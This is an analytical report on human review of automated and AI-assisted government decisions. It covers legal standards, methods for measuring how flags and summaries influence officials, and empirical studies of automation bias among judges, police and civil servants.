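EU law requires human review of selections in air passenger screening, where mistakes are common. Under an EU directive, governments process large amounts of booking data, including data on everyone flying between the EU and other countries, to find people linked to terrorism or serious crime. Software compares the data with databases and with criteria fixed in advance. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice upheld the scheme but restricted it to what was strictly necessary.

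Verfassungsblog (2023) reports that the judges acknowledged a "fairly substantial number" of false positives and thought the system's appropriateness essentially depended on people checking the results properly. A person must therefore review each match before the police or another authority receives it. Governments must set clear rules for these reviews, with objective criteria for deciding whether a match is valid. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* adds that, after the administrative procedure, the people affected must be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court.

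This is much more than the childcare officials had. But the duty of individual review covers only matches, not the passengers the software passes over. That is defensible because the search is itself an intrusion, and checking a random sample of unmatched passengers would mean investigating people under no suspicion. Opening a random complaint, by contrast, does not burden the tenant, who asked for it, and exposes the agent to a few questions at most. For passenger data, testing the criteria themselves is probably a better safeguard against missed cases. The judges required governments to review regularly whether the criteria remain strictly necessary, and wanted data protection supervisors to have access to them.

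In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that an agency's decision not to take enforcement action is "presumed immune from judicial review". Prisoners awaiting execution had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use in lethal injections of drugs it had not approved for that purpose, and the agency had refused. The presumption against review does not hold if Congress has limited the agency's discretion and set meaningful standards for it. The majority reasoned that an agency has to weigh its resources and priorities, and that it generally does not use its power to coerce anyone when it refuses to act.

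Under this rule an American Lettings Authority would face little legal risk over the 9,000 unread complaints. But the rule fits less well when nobody has read a complaint than when an official has read it and decided that her time is better spent elsewhere. The judges trusted the agency's judgement about priorities, and the Authority exercised that judgement only once, when it adopted the tool and its limit. A tenant would probably do better to challenge that general choice than the lack of response to her own complaint, although the same presumption might apply.

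Under the concurring opinions, she might still be able to challenge the refusal. As ELR's *Heckler v. Chaney* summarises them, Justice Brennan thought courts could still review a refusal that violated constitutional rights, rested on a mistaken belief that the agency lacked jurisdiction, formed part of a pattern of ignoring clear legislation, or resulted from bribery. A refusal that resulted from a tool ranking a complaint low because of the tenant's race should fall into the first category. Justice Marshall would have gone further and made refusals reviewable unless Congress clearly intended otherwise.

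### Facts that a summary leaves out

A tool that summarises a file selects what officials see in the same way, on a smaller scale. The Lettings Authority's language model condenses the tenancy contract, the bank records and both sides' messages into a page that contains some of the facts. The official can correct what is on the page, just as she can correct a false flag, but she can correct an omission only by going back to the file.

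In the Home Office's asylum pilot, specialists withdrew 9% of the summaries. At that rate, 90 of the Authority's 1,000 summaries would be faulty. The figure includes both errors and omissions. An official is more likely to notice an error, which may seem odd or contradict another document, than an omission, which usually leaves no trace on the page. The specialists were also looking for faults, so the figure is weak evidence of how many an official under pressure would find.

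Whether anyone discovers an omission depends on whom it harms. If the summary leaves out the bank transfer that proves the agent returned the deposit, he will see that the official's reasons don't mention it, and he will appeal. If it leaves out a message showing that he also kept a second tenant's deposit, the official fines him for only one breach and he has no reason to complain. The Authority's appeal figures would therefore reveal mostly the omissions that harmed agents. In asylum claims, even an omission that harms the applicant may go unnoticed, because the applicant may not know which passage of a 50-page transcript the official never saw.

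An official who receives a summary still has the whole file and a duty to consider it, whereas nobody had to open the 9,000 unflagged complaints. A language model could sift the evidence on the condition that *Morgan* set for an official's subordinates, that she still considers it herself. If she reads only the summary, the model has settled which evidence she considered, and her easy access to the rest is a weak reason to say that the model took no part in the decision.

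The Dutch regulator's standard for selection tools would also make sense for summaries. An official who relies on a summary would have to know what the model tends to leave out, for instance dates, qualifications or anything the applicant mentioned only once. The Authority could find out much as it checks unflagged complaints, by picking some files at random, having a second official read them in full and list the facts that bear on the fine, and comparing her list with the summary. This is slower than reading the summary for mistakes, but a reader who starts from the summary is unlikely to think of what it omits.

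### People also select unevenly

The best reply is that a regulator with staff to open only 1,000 of 10,000 files must leave 9,000 unopened whatever method it uses. Before the tool, clerks skimmed the complaints and chose some, took them in order of arrival, or favoured tenants who telephoned every week, and nobody recorded why. A tool that finds 350 breaches may well find more than the clerks did.

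The Dutch scandal supports both the criticism and the reply. Amnesty International describes officials who searched their databases by nationality without the model's help. After an alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Dutch welfare offices have also long relied on investigators known as "toothbrush counters". The Pulitzer Center describes one who recorded a male friend's visits to a woman, suspecting that he might be giving her money. The welfare office cut her benefits, and she won them back in court.

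These examples are a good reason not to treat human selection as the safe alternative, but they don't show that selection is not a decision, since the officials who picked out 6,047 people for their nationality plainly decided something. An authority that has to justify its tool's criteria should have to justify its clerks' habits too. The tool may even be easier to examine, because the Authority can submit the same complaint under two surnames and compare the scores, which it cannot do with a clerk who remembers the first one. But a clerk who skims the pile may notice a complaint unlike any she has seen before, while a tool trained on past breaches may give it a low score.

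It is harder to settle what the Authority owes each person it passes over. Writing individual reasons for 9,000 closed complaints would take up staff who should be investigating the rest, and reasons written by software would tell tenants little. The Authority could promise that an official will look at any closed complaint if the tenant asks. But if one tenant in ten asked, officials would have 900 more files to open, nearly as many as they can examine in a year. Confident and persistent tenants would probably ask most often, so the promise could also bring back some of the unevenness the tool was meant to remove. Publishing the criteria and opening 100 unflagged files at random would take far less staff time and would not depend on which tenants ask.

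## How to measure a tool's effect on decisions

The Lettings Authority can estimate how many breaches its tool missed by opening a random sample of unflagged files. This sample does not show how much a flag changes what officials do with the files they read. Anyone who thinks influence on the outcome counts needs to know the size of that effect, and the figure people usually offer is poor evidence of it.

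### The agreement rate

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which officials do what the tool suggests, and the override rate is the share in which they don't. Nevada's contract for drafting appeal rulings measures success by the agreement rate. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a comparison of six state and county tools, uses the override rate to judge whether human oversight exists only on paper. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, would treat an official's never overriding a system as evidence that there is no meaningful oversight.

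An official and a tool may agree because both are right, so agreement alone doesn't show that the tool affected the decision. Suppose an agent's bank records plainly show that he kept a deposit. The tool flags the complaint, and the official investigates it, as she would have done without the flag. Another official investigates everything the tool flags and never looks at the bank records. Both leave the same entry in the Authority's files. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes cases where the advice matched the view a person already held from its measure of reliance, because nobody can tell whether she relied on the advice.

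Even if one official agrees with the tool on every file, that proves little about whether she defers to it. An official who judges every file for herself and tends to agree with the tool 95% of the time still has about a 36% chance of agreeing with it on 20 files in a row.

A low agreement rate is ambiguous too. Officials may override a tool often because they are careful, because the tool is bad, or because they disagree more or less at random. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, treats frequent overrides as a warning about the tool. According to its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, an institution should not put a system into use if people have to keep intervening to make it work properly. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual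 cases alongside the figures, since a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight.

### The difference a flag makes

To measure influence, the Authority has to know what officials would have done with the same complaints if they had not seen the flags. It cannot observe one official deciding one complaint both ways. But it can hide the flag on a random half of the complaints that the tool flags, and then compare the two halves:

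effect = P(action | flag shown) − P(action | flag withheld)

P(action | flag shown) is the probability that officials act on a complaint when they can see its flag, and P(action | flag withheld) is the probability that they act when they cannot. The Authority decides in advance what counts as action, for example opening an investigation or imposing a fine. The same comparison works when the tool produces a summary or a proposed fine instead of a flag.

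Both probabilities concern complaints that the tool would flag, so the tool has to score every complaint, including those whose flags officials will not see. Comparing flagged complaints with unflagged ones would not isolate the tool's effect, because a good tool flags the more serious complaints, and officials would act on those more often even if they ignored the flags.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of this kind at a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff calculated the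 scores in every case but gave the judge the scores and recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk issued the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which were coming, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

The trial's results show that the agreement rate can be misleading. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses later data from the trial. Calculations from its figures show that the judge agreed with the tool in 76% of cases when the recommendation was visible and 70% when it was hidden. Where the tool recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 52% of cases with the printout and 43% without, an effect of about 8 points.

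The Authority would have to make sure that officials cannot infer anything from a missing flag. If it hid only the flags, an official might assume that the tool had cleared an unmarked file, and the tool's effect would look larger than it is. Dane County avoided this because odd-numbered cases had no printout, whatever their scores. The Authority could likewise hide all of the tool's output on odd-numbered complaints and tell officials that it had done so.

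Officials who see flags every day learn what the tool tends to flag. When the Authority hides a flag, they may still treat the complaint as if it were flagged, which makes the tool's effect look smaller. The Authority could instead show flags to some officials and not to others. But with only ten officials, one or two unusually strict people could account for the whole difference between the two groups.

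### Two trials at the Lettings Authority

Suppose the Authority runs a trial at its northern and southern offices. Each office receives 400 complaints that the tool has flagged. Officials see the flag on 200 of them and decide which of the 400 to investigate.

| Office | Investigated with flag shown | Investigated with flag withheld | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 points |
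| Southern | 190 of 200 (95%) | 186 of 200 (93%) | 2 points |

The trial suggests that the tool influenced the northern officials more than the southern ones. The northern officials investigated 40 more complaints when they could see the flags, a 50% increase, while the southern officials would have investigated nearly all of theirs anyway. Agreement rates alone give the opposite impression, because the southern officials seem to do whatever the tool suggests and the northern officials, who reject two flags in five, seem independent.

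Chance could explain some of this. With 200 complaints on each side, the northern result is compatible with a true effect between about 10 and 30 points. The southern result is compatible with no effect, and with one as large as 7 points. The southern effect may also be small because the officials there, if they have worked with the tool for years, have adopted its criteria as their own. Hiding a flag for one case would not undo that.

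### Why the difference is a minimum

The 20 points in the northern office are a net figure, because a flag usually prompts an investigation but can also prevent one. For example, a flag that marks a complaint as a deposit dispute may lead the official to go straight to the bank records, which clear the agent. Without the flag, she might have read the whole file and noticed that the gas safety certificate was missing.

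Out of every 100 flagged complaints, let *a* be the number that officials would investigate only if they saw the flag, and *b* the number that they would investigate only if they didn't. The flag changes *a* + *b* decisions, but the trial measures *a* − *b*, so it undercounts the changed decisions unless *b* is zero.

In the northern office, *b* could be as high as 40, because officials without the flag investigated 40 complaints in 100 and the flag cannot have prevented more than those 40 investigations. In that case *a* would be 60, and the flag would have changed all 100 decisions even though the measured effect is 20 points. So the trial shows only that the flag changed between 20% and 100% of the northern office's decisions.

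Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that more data of the same kind could not narrow this range. He studied how many people a new policy harms when its average effect looks neutral or good, but the arithmetic is the same. *b* cannot exceed either the share of complaints that officials investigate without the flag or the share that they leave alone with it. The southern officials left alone 5 in 100 flagged complaints, so *b* is at most 5 there, and the flag changed between 2% and 12% of decisions.

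The Authority can narrow the range by separating complaints that officials treat differently. Suppose half the northern complaints concern deposits and half concern repairs:

| Northern complaints | Investigated with flag shown | Investigated with flag withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Repairs | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

The totals are still 120 and 80. But officials left only 10 of the deposit complaints with a visible flag uninvestigated, and investigated only 10 of the repair complaints without one, so the flag cannot have prevented more than 10 investigations in either group. It therefore changed between 20% and 40% of decisions. Separating cases into groups can also reveal effects that cancel out in the average. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found little overall effect but suggestive evidence that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter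 for men it rated as risky.

### Weaker methods where an authority cannot randomise

An authority can still learn something from other comparisons if it has too few cases for a trial or if legislation requires officials to see everything on file.

The Lettings Authority could compare decisions before and after it introduced the tool. It would run the tool over last year's complaints, pick out those the tool would have flagged, and check how many of them officials investigated. If the share investigated rose from 40% to 60% after the tool arrived, the flags might be the reason, but so might a new director or a newspaper story about dishonest agents. Introducing the tool in one office at a time helps, because the offices still waiting for it show the effect of other changes.

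Ben-Michael and colleagues mention studies that compare cases on either side of a score threshold. If the Authority flags complaints that score 70 or more, those scoring 69 and 71 are probably much alike, so a jump in investigations at 70 is good evidence that the flag caused it. This comparison doesn't measure the flag's effect on complaints that score 95.

Officials could also record their own view before the tool reveals its flag, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls pre-commitment. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that without both the initial and final answers, researchers cannot separate reliance on the tool from what would have happened anyway. If an official writes "close" and changes it to "investigate" after seeing the flag, the Authority has evidence of the tool's effect on that particular complaint, which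 a randomised trial cannot provide. If the Authority later learns which answer was right, it can also tell whether the official dropped a correct view or corrected a mistake.

Asking officials to record a view before they see the tool's flag changes the behaviour being measured. Officials may be reluctant to abandon a view they have written down, so the record may understate how much flags influence officials who see them from the start. The method also misses how a flag guides reading, because officials read the file before the flag appears. And officials who know that a flag is coming may take less care over their first answer.

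Review times are easy to collect and can show that an official did not read a file, but they don't measure how much a tool influenced the decision. Caputo suggests random audits to find officials who approve recommendations faster than they could physically check them. An official who approves a proposed fine eight seconds after opening a 50-page file has not read it, though the approval may still be right if the case is simple. A long review proves much less, since she may have been on the phone, or may have read everything and still followed the tool's recommendation.

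An authority can also plant errors. The EDPS recommends regularly introducing simulated anomalies, where this does not harm individuals or the officials' performance, and recording how accurately and quickly officials respond. The Authority could invent 20 complaints in which the bank records clear the agent but the tool flags him. If officials investigate 12 of them, that looks like automation bias, but they might have misread some of the records even without the flags. To check, the Authority would have to give other officials the same files without flags. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, and officials who expect tests may be more alert than usual.

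Finally, an authority could compare officials who differ in how often they override the tool. If it allocates files at random and one official overrides 2% of flags while a colleague overrides 25%, the difference comes from the officials, not their files, so some outcomes depend on which official handles the file. The comparison does not show how the flags affected either official, because both always saw them. The first may have better reasons to agree. If senior staff receive the difficult files instead, the difference in override rates may come from the files. A high override rate does not prove skill either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes evidence that some judges outperform algorithmic recommendations, but that evidence comes from a study of only 62 judges.

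### Withholding a useful flag

A trial that withholds a useful flag from some officials may harm people. In the northern office, officials who did not see the flag left 120 complaints alone, and some of those tenants may have been right. In those cases, the Authority would have known that its tool supported the tenant and hidden this from the only person who could help.

One reply is that the Authority does not know whether the flag is useful until it has tested it. Suppose the northern officials found 70 breaches in the 120 complaints they investigated with the flag, and 50 in the 80 they investigated without it. Nobody knows how many breaches were in the complaints they did not investigate. But since the Authority divided the complaints at random, both groups should contain about the same number of breaches, so officials without the flag missed about 20 more. They also investigated 20 fewer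 agents who had done nothing wrong, 30 against 50. Ben-Michael and colleagues use this reasoning to compare the errors judges make with and without a tool, even though they cannot count all the errors in either group. In their trial the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, so it is not safe to assume that withholding a tool harms people.

This reply is weaker once there is good evidence that the tool helps. The Authority should then stop the trial or protect the people affected. It could reveal the hidden flag after the official has recorded her decision but before the decision takes effect, and ask a colleague to review the case if the flag and the decision conflict. An authority whose tool flags children in danger or emergency calls might reasonably decide that even a short delay is too risky and use invented cases instead.

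The objection also leaves out the agents, some of whom benefit when the Authority hides a flag. If staff can handle only a fixed number of investigations, hiding some flags mostly changes which tenants get help.

### What an average proves about one person

An agent who asks a court to set aside his fine wants to know whether the flag affected his own case. The effect measured in the northern office is an average, and no trial can show what would have happened to him without the flag. According to the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on solely automated decisions, what is true of much of a population may not be true of an individual, and the rules concern decisions about individuals.

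The average still limits what either side can plausibly claim. Northern officials investigated 60 complaints in 100 with the flag and 40 without it, so the flag made the difference in at least 20 of those 60. For an agent they investigated after seeing the flag, the probability that it made the difference is therefore at least one in three if nothing else distinguishes his case, and it could be as high as one. For an agent in the southern office, the same calculation gives a probability between 2% and 7%. The southern agent would need strong evidence from his own file, while the northern agent has enough to justify asking what the official read and whether her notes contain reasons of her own.

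If the Authority hid the flag on an agent's complaint from the official, the agent cannot argue that she followed it, although the tool may still have sent his file to her. The objection matters less to whether the Authority should assess or disclose the tool, because those duties concern the tool's use across all cases.

### What authorities publish

Each method needs records that an authority must decide to keep.

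| Method | Records needed for each case |
|---|---|
| Showing or withholding the flag | The tool's output, whether the official could see it, and her decision |
| Before and after | The output the tool would have given on old cases, and the decisions officials made |
| Recording a view first | The official's first view, the flag, and her final decision |
| Timing | When the official opened each document and when she decided |
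| Planted errors | The correct answer, and decisions with and without the flag |
| Comparing officials | Who decided, how the authority allocated the file, and whether she overrode the tool |

Most published information about government AI tools doesn't measure their effect on decisions. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact, according to Caputo. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's federal AI register, finds that many entries present tools as helping staff prioritise their work. Analysts still decide whether to escalate a case or dismiss a flag, but the tool has already shaped their choices. Such descriptions give a tool's purpose, but not how many cases analysts would have escalated without it.

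An authority that publishes results may still give only half of the comparison. For example, the Dutch benefits service's figure of 60% to 70% corresponds to P(action | flag shown). The files from other checks cannot supply the other half, P(action | flag not shown), because they concern different applications.

The EDPS wants EU institutions to collect much more, including override rates, reaction times, a sample of decision logs and the results of tests in which officials work without the tool. If an institution chose the cases for those tests at random, it could compare decisions made with and without the tool. But the checklist is for self-assessment, and institutions would report these measurements to management, not to the public. In the UK, the ICO (2026) has found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which is hard to correct if nobody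 outside them sees any figures.

Caputo would require American agencies to keep a dossier on each AI system that covers, among other things, whether reviewers use their discretion in practice, and to include it in the record that courts examine. People could then challenge a decision by pointing to gaps in the dossier. A public authority may have good reasons to keep a tool's rules secret, as the Home Office argued about its immigration tool, but the effect of a flag is easier to disclose. The Lettings Authority could publish that northern officials investigated 120 of 200 complaints with the flag and 80 of 200 without it, and nobody could use those numbers to avoid being flagged.

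## What studies find about officials who receive automated advice

Few authorities publish figures showing how much their tools change decisions, so most of the evidence comes from researchers. They have studied judges, police officers, child-welfare staff and other civil servants, with mixed results.

### Experiments of 2025 and 2026

The largest experiment took place in Pakistan's trial courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 judges from 118 courts to three groups. One group got an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in using it for judicial work. Another got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and a control group got only the course. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. It searched about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes,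 picked the ten passages most relevant to a judge's question and wrote an answer that cited them.

Judges who had the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as judges who had access to it but took only the general course. Districts with more of these specifically trained judges resolved more cases. A district with the median share of them resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly and the quality of the written rulings rose slightly. The researchers built the assistant and one of them gave the training, but they registered their analysis in advance.

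This is good evidence that a language model can help judges work faster, but it is little evidence about automation bias, because nobody gave the judges a wrong answer to see whether they noticed. Appeal figures are a weak substitute for that test, since they miss parties who cannot afford to appeal or do not realise that the judge relied on a misreported precedent. The trained judges' rulings contained more text that software classified as AI-generated, so some of the assistant's wording probably reached the parties. The judges also chose when to consult the assistant, whereas the Lettings Authority's tool puts a proposed fine in every file.

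Two other recent experiments did test wrong advice, but not on working officials. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with similar members of the public. The cadets had a more accurate idea of what AI can do and were less prone to automation bias. The paper attributes this to training, which is plausible, but people who choose a military career and get into West Point may differ from the public in other ways.

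In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants answered questions, consulted GPT-3.5 and answered again. Their estimated chance of being right rose from 56% to 69%. Their actual accuracy afterwards was 71%, below the 75% the model achieved alone. They could partly tell good advice from bad, but they moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong. On average, someone who first gave the model's answer a 50% chance of being right would have raised that to about 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong. The study was not about officials, who have legal duties and usually know more about their subject, and GPT-3.5 is much weaker than the models an authority could buy today.

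None of these experiments gave working officials wrong advice from a language model. The best evidence on how officials respond to wrong advice is older and concerns scores and recommendations.

### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the tool missed

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the tool did not point it out.

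*Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, made the distinction well known through a laboratory experiment. Students performed a simulated flight task that required them to watch gauges and respond to events. Some had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students knew that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

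The experiment showed that a good aid can make people perform worse on the cases it gets wrong. But it took place in a laboratory with students, and the correct answer was always visible on a gauge. An official can check a tool's advice against a bank statement somewhat as the students could check the gauge, but has nothing equally certain to check it against when deciding whether an agent is a "fit and proper person".

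The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes both errors and how they vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people expect to be for the result. People also show the opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, in which they ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are.

Researchers have tested officials mostly for errors of commission, which are easier to study because they can give an official a wrong score and see what she does. To count errors of omission in real files, they would have to know everything she should have found.

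### Dutch civil servants and a teacher's score

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people acted as members of a school board. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Half read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that human consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate.

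The researchers designed the study so that the teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation. A participant who dismissed her had therefore followed the score over the written evaluations.

| Participants | Followed the score when it came from an algorithm | Followed the score when it came from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
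| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation, whether the scores came from an algorithm or from consultants. In the two citizen groups combined, the rates of deference to the algorithm and to the consultants differed by 0.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The data are compatible with citizens deferring more to the algorithm by up to about 4 points, so a large effect is unlikely.

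The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. They answered a few weeks after the Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference was small enough to be due to chance (6.9% against 8.8%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore think that the scandal made officials cautious and that the caution might not last.

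These are the best experiments on automation bias among civil servants, but they test a narrow question. Every participant saw a score, so the researchers could measure whether people trust an algorithm more than an expert, but not how much seeing a score changes a decision. The contradicting evidence also appeared next to the score in a small table, whereas an asylum official would have to find it in a 50-page transcript. And nobody knew which teacher was really the weakest, so it is unclear whether participants were right to reject a score they had been told was 95% accurate.

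### Advice that fits what officials already think

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether people follow advice selectively, when it matches a stereotype. In the second and third experiments, half the participants saw the lowest score next to the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, and the others saw it next to a typical Dutch surname.

Among citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% (roughly 47 of 383) dismissed the teacher with the low score when she had the Moroccan name, and 8.6% (roughly 35 of 409) did so when she had the Dutch one. The difference is just significant on a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction (p = 0.042), but not on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). Most of the gap came from participants who thought that consultants had produced the scores, of whom 12.9% dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan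 name and 6.2% the one with the Dutch name. When the scores came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The researchers could not establish that these two gaps differed, so the experiment is weak evidence that algorithms in particular encourage this bias.

Civil servants did the reverse, dismissing 5.0% of the teachers with the Moroccan name and 8.3% of the others. The researchers suggest that officials may have learned from the scandal or wanted to appear fair, particularly as a panel linked to the government had invited them. Training might also make civil servants less biased, but the researchers doubt this because other studies have found discrimination by trained officials.

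Officials can also prefer advice that matches their professional judgement. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three invented incidents, such as the robbery of a cash machine, and asked them where to wait for the fleeing suspects. An AI system recommended one of two places. The researchers knew from interviews with officers which place officers would probably choose without the advice. For the robbery, it was the one near the motorway.

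Officers trusted the recommendation more when it matched their own judgement, but the difference was modest, about 5.3 against 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. Even recommendations that didn't match scored above the midpoint. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it. As in the teacher experiments, there was no correct answer, so the study cannot show whether the officers' judgement was better than the system's.

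Records from real courts show a similar pattern with more serious consequences. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's summary of research by Megan Stevenson, judges released more people at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. Each of these overrides would look like independent judgement in a court's statistics.

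An official's freedom to disagree with automated advice does not always protect the person concerned. A prejudiced official will not correct a tool that shares her prejudice, and she may override a fair tool for the wrong people. Officials who decide without a tool are not neutral either. *Man and machine* lists studies of judges' own biases and describes extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases that courts had assigned at random.

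### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

The strongest evidence that officials can catch a tool's mistakes comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether the county should investigate hotline reports that a child may be at risk. In August 2016 the county gave them a risk assessment tool. It uses public records about everyone connected with the call to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home after an investigation, and how likely someone is to call about that child again. The worker sees the highest result as a score from 1 to 20.

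If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the tool marks the call for mandatory investigation. A worker who wants to close it anyway needs her supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, for example where a record should have shown that something applied to the family. As a result, some workers had seen the wrong score, and some calls had been wrongly given or denied the mandatory label. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Workers had changed their decisions markedly once the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The tool had no significant effect on racial or social disparities at the level the researchers examined.

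The workers could do this because they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records themselves. A worker who read about an earlier investigation had reason to doubt a low score that did not reflect it.

This finding has limits. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. The recalculated score is itself only a prediction, so the study shows that workers leaned towards the better score, not that they protected more children. A missing record is also easier to notice than a bias the model learned from old cases, because nothing in the family's file would contradict the biased score. These workers had screened calls without the tool until 2016, and staff who have never done so might be less ready to doubt it.

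In Maryland, people made errors in working out the sentences recommended to judges. According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to go along with ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. No AI was involved, but this suggests that the same officials can be alert to one kind of error and miss another.

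### The bail trial in Wisconsin

The trial of pretrial risk scores in Dane County is the best experiment with real decisions. Seeing the scores changed the judge's decisions only modestly. The scores come from nine factors, including age but mostly drawn from the defendant's criminal record. Imai and colleagues note that the judge also had other information and was free to accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

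In a later analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following the tool's recommendations would generally have led to worse decisions than the judge made, with or without the tool. On this evidence, the judge was right not to follow it more often.

The result comes from interim data on one county, where the judge saw the scores in only half of the cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to examine how a trial's design can change what it measures. In one of its models, a judge responds more to recommendations when she sees them in a larger share of her cases. If real judges behave like that, the trial understates the effect of showing the scores in every case.

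A second randomised trial of the same tool, in Utah, should allow a finer comparison of a judge alone, a judge with the tool, and the tool alone. *Triage Score* (2026) explains that the researchers have all the information the judges saw, including the affidavits in which police state their grounds for an arrest.

### Low override rates in Poland and Spain

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what kind of help they could receive. Clerks interviewed each person, entered the answers and could change the resulting profile. They did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish campaign group. Niklas later pointed to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors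 and a belief that the software was objective as reasons. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after a ruling by its Constitutional Tribunal.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection the police provide. In a 2022 external audit, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the system's level in about 95% of cases.

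These figures cannot prove automation bias, though many people cite them as proof, since officials may be agreeing with a tool that is right. The figures also depend on what each system counts as an override. Spanish officers may raise the level of risk but not lower it, so an officer who thinks the level is too high has to leave it and is counted as agreeing. In Poland, a clerk who knew how the software worked could have got the profile she wanted by recording the answers differently, and no override would have appeared in the records.

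In both countries the officials also supplied the information used to produce the advice. An officer who believes a woman is in serious danger will probably answer the questionnaire in a way that reflects that belief, so part of the score is the officer's own opinion.

An override rate sets an upper limit on the share of mistakes that officials could have corrected. In Poland, clerks changed the software's profile for 0.58 people in 100. If the software put 5 people in 100 in the wrong profile, the clerks corrected at most 12% of its mistakes, even if every change was justified. If it was wrong about 1 person in 100, they could have corrected up to 58%. Nobody can say how well the clerks performed without knowing how accurate the software was, but a very low override rate is reassuring only if somebody has shown that the tool rarely errs.

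### What 106 experiments show together

Each of these studies concerns one tool and one group of people. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, people or AI, by 0.23. The loss was concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while people with AI tended to gain in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

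People working with an AI usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI's alone, as in the GPT-3.5 experiment. A likely reason is that people who know a subject well can also tell when advice about it is wrong. People who know less than the AI tend to reject some of its good advice and accept some of its bad advice.

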